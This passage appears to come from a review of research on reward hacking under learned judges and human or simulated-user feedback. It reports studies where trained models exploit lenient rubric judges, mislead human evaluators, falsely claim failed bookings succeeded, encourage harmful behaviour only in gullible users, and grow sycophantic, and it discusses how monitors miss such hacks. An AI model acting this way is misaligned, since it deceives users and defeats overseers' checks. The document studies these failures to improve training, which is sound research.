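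The exploitation rate covers only what changed since the last checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the answers were hacks or that the policy was worse than before training. If the policy gains ten credits and four are wrong, and later gains six and four are wrong, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of new wrong credits is the same. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 around the middle, then slipped to 0.36. Much of the rise in the exploitation rate may therefore reflect real improvement ending. Hacking should begin at that point, according to the account that divides a judge's score into quality, bias and noise.

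Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded 1,000 examples. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain, although the paper reports 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The decline under the weak judge therefore does not depend on the panel or the training rubrics. But the final weak-judge policy scored well above the untrained one. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a fall below the starting level, so the policy did not meet it on this benchmark.

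### Three recurring errors

For each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had been mistaken, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. For example, an answer might recommend paracetamol without stating the maximum dose, when the criterion required both.
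- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. If an answer advised asking a doctor before taking ibuprofen, the judge might credit it with explaining the risk of bleeding.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched the topic instead of the specific claim, as when it accepted a remark about stomach upset for a criterion about stomach ulcers.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from weaknesses particular to one model. All three kinds are errors of leniency because the exploitation rate counts only credits that stricter judges refuse. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose rejections it was explaining, so the classification assumes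 that the panel was right.

These errors also don't require strange behaviour from the policy. The untrained policy already produces many answers that cover only half of a criterion, so training can increase wrong credits from the start, without the policy first having to discover a rare trick.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the panel and changed its instructions. The three models compared answers from the untrained policy with answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge, on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, were:

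| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions probably increased their preference for the untrained policy's short answers. The researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so we do not know whether doctors would share its overall preference.

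The content of the rubrics offers a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

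Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met, so these answers may have had more errors mainly because they were longer. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding errors, which they leave to later work.

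A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. Without the rubric, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of these runs, the trained policy won 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

HealthBench did not show this decline, because the policy trained under the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains there. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight rewards content. When the panel rated answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubric, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points. An independent benchmark can therefore confirm a judge's errors but miss something that its own rubrics also leave out.

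### A check that needs no outside judge

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how much the policy's ordinary answers differ from those it would give if it could see the rubric.

The experimenter puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then calculates the probability of each answer twice, with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the average over these answers of

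log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training teaches the policy to write such answers unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering.

In all four runs, the gap followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or reversed in the middle of training, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The gap and the reference reward peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when relying on the training score.

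The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this for the weak judge by having the panel grade those answers. In medicine, the answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score reached without the rubric at any point in this training.

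The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to follow its rubric, but not why. It uses an answer written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so a policy whose answers became longer and less accurate because the rubric rewarded coverage would appear to be improving, as happened under the strong judge.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a different model family and reference. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub prompts, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of benchmark questions. The two studies share an author, a weak judge and a source of rubrics, so they are not fully independent.

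With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. By then, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

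Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in strictness could not produce these curves, because it would shift one curve up or down without making it fall as the other rises. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could produce them. For example, a stronger judge that disliked long answers would give lower scores as answers grew longer. The empty templates in the late answers make it more likely that the decline is real.

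Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by four points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both leads average two points, but the first is either four or zero, while the second is between one and three about 88% of the time. A template that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

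Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the largest policy over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores hardly changed. This dropout slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Removing about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than removing none. A rival method that put more weight on criteria where answers differed also did worse than the original rubric.

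The medical gain is too small to trust because nearly every result comes from one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria removed. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the medical gain for the 8-billion-parameter policy. This variation between runs also weakens the case for a refinement that removes similar criteria together. They report a 2.8-point advantage for the refinement on the 4-billion-parameter policy, based on the later run with it and the later run without it. Using both runs of each kind reduces the advantage to about 0.9 points. The science gain of 7 points is better evidence, and the direction was consistent across policy sizes.

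Dropout also doesn't fix omissions in the rubric, because it removes criteria and never adds a penalty for something the rubric doesn't mention. The evaluation questions had their own rubrics, so the experiment could not show whether judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers.

### Planted biases

Researchers in these studies had to infer the judge's existing flaws from another judge's marks. Wang and colleagues instead planted a flaw when they reproduced hacking in rubric-based training. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer by the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 when it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see exactly how much of a rising reward came from the bonus.

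In the medical task, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It ended below its starting score, which makes this a clearer loss than in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The policies that learned to use favoured words or phrases of blessing scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of the benefit of training but stayed above the starting score.

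Self-praise took hold latest, after more than 450 steps in both tasks, whereas the preference for particular words took hold at step 91 in the medical one. (One table in the paper appears to list the medical run with the onset at step 460 under favoured words, but the text and the detection results assign it to self-praise.)

The hack then spread at a rate that depended on how hard it was to perform. The untrained policy could produce the favoured words every time it was asked, but the favoured format only 66% of the time. In the instruction-following task, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

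Because the onsets of hacking were known, the runs could also be used to test detection. A language-model agent compared early and late training logs without seeing the separate bonus. Its estimates of when hacking began in the six runs with hacking were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six hacks. Self-praise in a single answer may look like a matter of style, and it becomes suspicious only when it grows more frequent.

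The experiment measured quality by the score without the bonus, which is a weaker reference than a panel of different models. The same model produced that score and detected the planted feature, so any bias it already had counted as quality.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A developer who tests a judge before training can find many flaws that the policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw the policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some judges accepted a lone opening brace or just the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

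They predict which patterns the policy will exploit sooner by calculating each pattern's exposure, which is how often the untrained policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers in each training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though a test of the judge alone would rank the second as the worse flaw.

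In the main experiment, 12 of 36 runs led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers then recorded predictions based on exposure for ten new runs before training. In four runs, they blocked one pattern and correctly predicted the next one in three. In the other six, only two patterns competed, and all six predictions were correct.

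Training favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Using this difference in the prediction instead of the acceptance rate, and adjusting for the spread of scores, makes the link with the covariance law explicit. These changes also better separated the patterns that the policy exploited from those it did not. The difference helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A fake answer that passes gains much more when the judge accepts 20% of all answers to a problem than when it accepts 64%, because fewer of the other answers in its group pass.

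A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in one. Repairing the first flaw that a policy exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy exploited a different one.

These results come from an artificial setup, in which the researchers first taught the policy to produce the 14 patterns more often. The untrained policy had produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and policies without this preparation never exploited the judge within 300 steps. Partial answers to rubric criteria are far more common than these patterns, which may be why wrong credits were frequent at Mahmoud and colleagues' first checkpoint. But nobody has tested whether exposure predicts which rubric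 criteria a policy will exploit.

### Generated rubrics under attack

Rubrics can also contain criteria that are wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence contained no trials of prevention. A model-generated rubric awarded full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, treating missing evidence as proof of no effect. An answer that gave this number scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence scored 36.

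For each question, Qin and colleagues prepared a certificate, a list of claims that the evidence does and does not permit. One model generated a rubric without seeing the certificate, and another wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible on it. The rubric counted as exploited if this answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as an honest answer. Across 11 rubric-writing models, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited on 150 questions, and 36% to 98% on 45 questions chosen for their difficulty. On the difficult questions, none of the rubrics written from the certificates were exploited.

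An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. For the model with the lowest failure rate on the difficult questions, the rate fell from 36% to 22%, a difference that chance could explain. Results also varied between rubrics from the same model. One model wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult questions, and on 27 of them some rubrics were exploited and others weren't.

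These rates come from a model that was instructed to attack the rubric, and no policy was trained. When an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 questions without seeing the rubric, 13 questions had at least one honest answer, and the answer that scored highest on the rubric was honest for all 13. Choosing the best of five applies very little optimisation pressure, so this result does not predict what training would do. It shows that a rubric with exploitable criteria can still help select among ordinary answers.

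### What a reference panel can establish

Qin and colleagues also measured how much their results depended on the model that checked answers against the certificates. They ran three checking models on the same attack answers and scores for 45 rubrics. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged every answer that Claude flagged, so the models seem to differ mainly in strictness. A person agreed with Claude on 38 of 40 other answers, but that does not show which model was right about these 45.

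Mahmoud and colleagues' unanimity rule limits the effect of one unusually strict judge, but the exploitation rate still depends on the panel's standard. They compared the panel with human experts, using macro-F1 scores out of 100, to show how far that standard can be trusted.

| Judge | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
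| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so we have little reason to assume that the panel is right when all its members reject a criterion that judge credited. The 15% to 28% exploitation rates under the strong judge may include many borderline criteria on which people would also disagree. The weak judge agreed less with both the panel and the experts, so the difference between the weak and strong judges is more credible than either absolute rate.

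Requiring three models to agree brought the verdict no closer to the experts' marks than using a single model. Each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. These rates are on a different scale from macro-F1, but they suggest that all three models share much of the panel's disagreement with the experts. Some of that disagreement may come from inconsistency among the experts and some from errors the models share, and adding more models of the same kind would correct neither.

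A constant error in the panel could raise or lower every exploitation rate, but it would not easily explain a rise during training under one judge and not the other. An error that grows with answer length could explain it. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, so a panel that overlooked material in long answers would count more credits as wrong under the weak judge. The fall in HealthBench scores is some evidence against this, though another language model graded that test too. The experts had marked answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not the long answers from late in training. Doctors could test whether the panel remained as accurate by marking a sample of new credits from early and late checkpoints.

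## Experiments with human evaluators and user feedback

A panel of language models may judge an answer differently than a doctor would. To test whether training makes answers more misleading to people, researchers therefore need human evaluators and a way to tell when those evaluators are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by having people evaluate answers to tasks with known solutions.

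### Persuasive arguments and unreadable programs

In the first task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B separately against two reward models. One imitated human judgements of such arguments, and the other the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

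In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model writes programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers instead rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of its problem's tests (problems had 34 tests on average). This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

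People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which model had written them. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 problems.

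| Training reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, the readers were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than chance.

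The last column includes only problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong, or about 100 per set-up, judging from the sampling method. If one person judged each answer, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 38 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size. The evidence for programs is weaker. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the model was trained, but with so few students the result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

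The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable and its arguments were more consistent. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed the students to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

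Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the proxy. Correctness then improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the proxy were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The policy never received the evaluators' verdicts in any of these runs, but the behavior it learned from a reward model or from two simple tests also led people to accept wrong answers.

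### A reward model that could not see the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the study's claim to have used a standard training procedure. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so these models could assess whether an argument sounded right but not whether the answer was true. The policy received only the first 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question, so the policy could usually do little except guess and argue persuasively.

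Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, which used the general reward model. With the original code, they reproduced the rise in proxy reward and a slight fall in accuracy. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original study. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original decline.

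The original team stood by their conclusions and replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to represent supervisors who have no time to check long documents. The paper had not explained this choice. The evaluators were somewhat like those supervisors, since a person reading at ordinary speed gets through about a fifth of the passage in three minutes.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and their findings do not contradict the result that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. They object to treating that result as typical, because training made the policy more accurate when the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. The question task is therefore best read as evidence about scorers who lack the information they need, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analysed in theory.

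The programming result is more credible. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a 384-token limit on programs might have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they did not run a corrected version.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation, so the model could learn tricks that work on particular users. With paid raters, who are usually anonymous to the model, it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

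In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), language models simulated the users and gave all the ratings, and no real person took part. In each round, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce more conversations like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst.

In one environment, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another environment, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

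Most real people would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a minority of "gameable" users, who give good ratings to harmful answers, and a majority who preferred sound advice. The background information described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. It still did this when the background information replaced the word "gullible" with other clues.

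An average over all users can almost completely hide harmful behavior toward a small group. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with the 2% of users who are gameable, and never to anyone else. Its overall rate is 1.8%, and a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 40% chance of seeing no harmful advice. A test set of any size that included no gameable users would give a rate of zero. Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests and one toxic-language test on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores matched those of the original model.

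The usual fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data to training improved public test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice in the therapy conversations. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder for a judge to recognise as a hack. Separate rates for different groups of users would reveal more than an average, but the developer has to know which groups to separate. Examining conversations that earned unusually high ratings during training is a sensible way to find them.

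The 2% figure is an assumption rather than an estimate of how many people behave this way. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of the resulting behaviour. They explained that testing on real users would be expensive and ethically difficult, and cited the study by Wen and colleagues as support from human subjects. That study now offers weaker support because it has been challenged, including by Micah Carroll, a joint first author of the work on simulated users. The experiments still show that if some users reward harmful answers and their conversations reveal this tendency, a model can learn to identify them during training. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

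They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is another case of under-optimisation and provides little evidence about multi-step hacking.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, and encouraging a user's bad idea is an extreme form of it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues provided some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy. But Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma's team explicitly instructed the model to deceive when testing whether sycophantic answers mislead people. The test therefore doesn't show what a model learns from training on approval.

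Williams and colleagues gave no such instruction. In their political conversations, the simulated users' questions revealed their opinions, and the assistant earned better ratings by agreeing. It already agreed often before training, and afterwards it agreed more strongly, even with extreme views. Together with the therapy results, this suggests that training on approval can produce sycophancy without anyone asking for it, though again the approval came from a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case involving real users, but a deployed product offers no controlled comparison.

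Wang and colleagues' survey groups sycophancy with excessive length and formatting as surface features that reward models mistake for quality. This description fits a model that flatters everyone better than one that flatters only when a user's background suggests it will work. Counting agreeable phrases across all users could detect indiscriminate flattery but miss the selective kind.

### Ratings given after the consequences

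Users who have been flattered or given a false booking confirmation rate the assistant too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback later. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant's own words influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method the paper introduces, a language model simulates what the user does next and the result. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

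They tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the three products on offer only by asking the assistant. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that does not meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 gets 0.8.

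Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and provided all the training feedback, so the training again used no human feedback. When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When Llama-2-7B learned from ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility both rose.

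Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on each kind of feedback. The participants chose from a fixed set of questions, read replies the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

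| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants looked equally good on the first rating, but the later differences are large and come from real people, which makes this the clearest human evidence of the three studies. The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, though, with ten people per model in each. The paper's very small p-values come from tests across individual participants, so they probably overstate how confident we can be that the result extends to other purchases. The purchases were also imaginary, so participants had no money at stake.

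### Whether hindsight brings back multi-step hacking

The MONA method avoids feedback given after the outcome. Responding to Liang and colleagues in their own paper, Farquhar and colleagues warn that such hindsight feedback can reintroduce multi-step hacks. They cite their loan experiment, where hacking returned once approval came from a frozen model's decisions. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to keep feedback based on foresight and address sycophancy, a single-step hack, by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate AI systems' work.

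Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant gains nothing by misdescribing a product, even if the simulator contains errors, because the simulator does not read what the assistant said. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, and therefore which outcome the simulator produces. If the simulator wrongly reported that one brand met every requirement, training would favour steering customers towards that brand. The loan agent steered the frozen model in a similar way.

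The two results are therefore compatible. In the shop, the simulated outcome matched the facts, and hindsight removed an incentive to lie. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded the wrong decision, so approval based on it did too. Hindsight helps when the overseer can judge outcomes better than promises. A shopper can easily see whether a television has 8K resolution, but a patient who feels better a week later may not know whether the treatment was sound.

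Neither group has tested the other's method. A direct test would be to plant a known error in the shop's simulator and check whether an assistant trained on hindsight learns to exploit it.

### People as evaluators and answer keys as the reference

A stronger judge can estimate how often a policy receives credit for wrong answers, but not whether a person would notice the errors, how confident they would be, or whether they would regret acting on the advice. Wen et al. and Liang et al. measured these directly. Both studies tested human approval against a separate reference, either an answer key or a table of product features. Judged by approval alone, the trained models in Wen et al.'s study would have appeared to improve by 6 to 14 points.

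This design therefore works only for tasks with checkable answers, but developers rely most on learned approval for tasks that have no answer key. The sessions were also short. A doctor who used the same assistant every day for a year might learn to spot its invented evidence, or might stop checking. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability and asked only whether each answer was correct. People who had to mark individual claims might be harder to mislead.

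The policies in these experiments had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and are far less capable than the assistants people use in 2026. Greater ability could push the results either way. A stronger policy can find the right answer more often, and in the corrected question task, accuracy and reward rose together. But it can also argue better for a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one or when the scorer cannot check. The 2024 findings still show that a policy trained on a flawed proxy can mislead people, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people. To update them, researchers would need to train current models with reward models that have the relevant documents, and give human evaluators enough time to read those documents.

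## Reports from developers' training and from deployed systems

Developers' reports cover large current models, production training and real users, which experimenters can seldom study. The reports rarely include a reference reward or a second training run for comparison. A report can be evidence about learned approval only if a learned model supplied the reward and some evidence links that reward to the behaviour. Two accounts from OpenAI come closest to meeting both conditions.

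### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

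With GPT-5.4, the words became more common again, and this time OpenAI found most of them in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality, a user-selected option that instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. The instruction could explain some of this difference even if training had no effect, because it asked for a style in which goblins tend to appear.

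OpenAI then looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the reward scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is the right comparison under the covariance law. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap in reward or how often the words appeared at the start of training, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly the habit should have spread. It also did not report rescoring the answers with the creature words removed, so it is unclear whether the words themselves raised the reward or whether a playful style that often included them did.

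The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without that instruction, and found that use increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. If both rates triple, the ratio between them stays the same. So if this pattern held throughout training, the reward made the words more common in both conditions but did not create the 78-fold difference between them, which must have come from the instruction or from something earlier.

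A second mechanism could then carry the habit into later models. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples without any reward. Suppose that 2% of answers mention a goblin, that developers keep the higher-scoring half of all answers, and that an answer with a goblin has a 70% chance of being in that half. Goblins then appear in 2.8% of the examples. A model that imitates them starts from 2.8%, and after five such rounds the rate would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did find many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

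OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal from training and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Removing the signal alone might not have been enough, because a model can learn a habit from its predecessor's answers without receiving the reward that produced it. An evaluator may therefore be unable to explain such a habit from the new model's own rewards.

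OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and does not describe how it worked. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Rogero (2026) calls it a reward model. This is probably right, since no simple program can check whether an answer is nerdy and playful, and developers who had written a rule themselves would presumably have noticed that it favoured goblins. The evidence linking the reward to the behaviour is strong for a report of this kind. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the words through training, though it did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward.

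The goblin metaphors count as reward hacking under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because they earned reward and the designers did not want them. They almost certainly do not count under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because a few odd metaphors would hardly make the model worse than it was before training. The case matters because the same process could spread a habit that is more harmful and cannot be measured by counting a distinctive word.

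### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about and why the company's checks did not stop it.

For an update like this, OpenAI tests several training changes separately and then combines them into one model. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes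 favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

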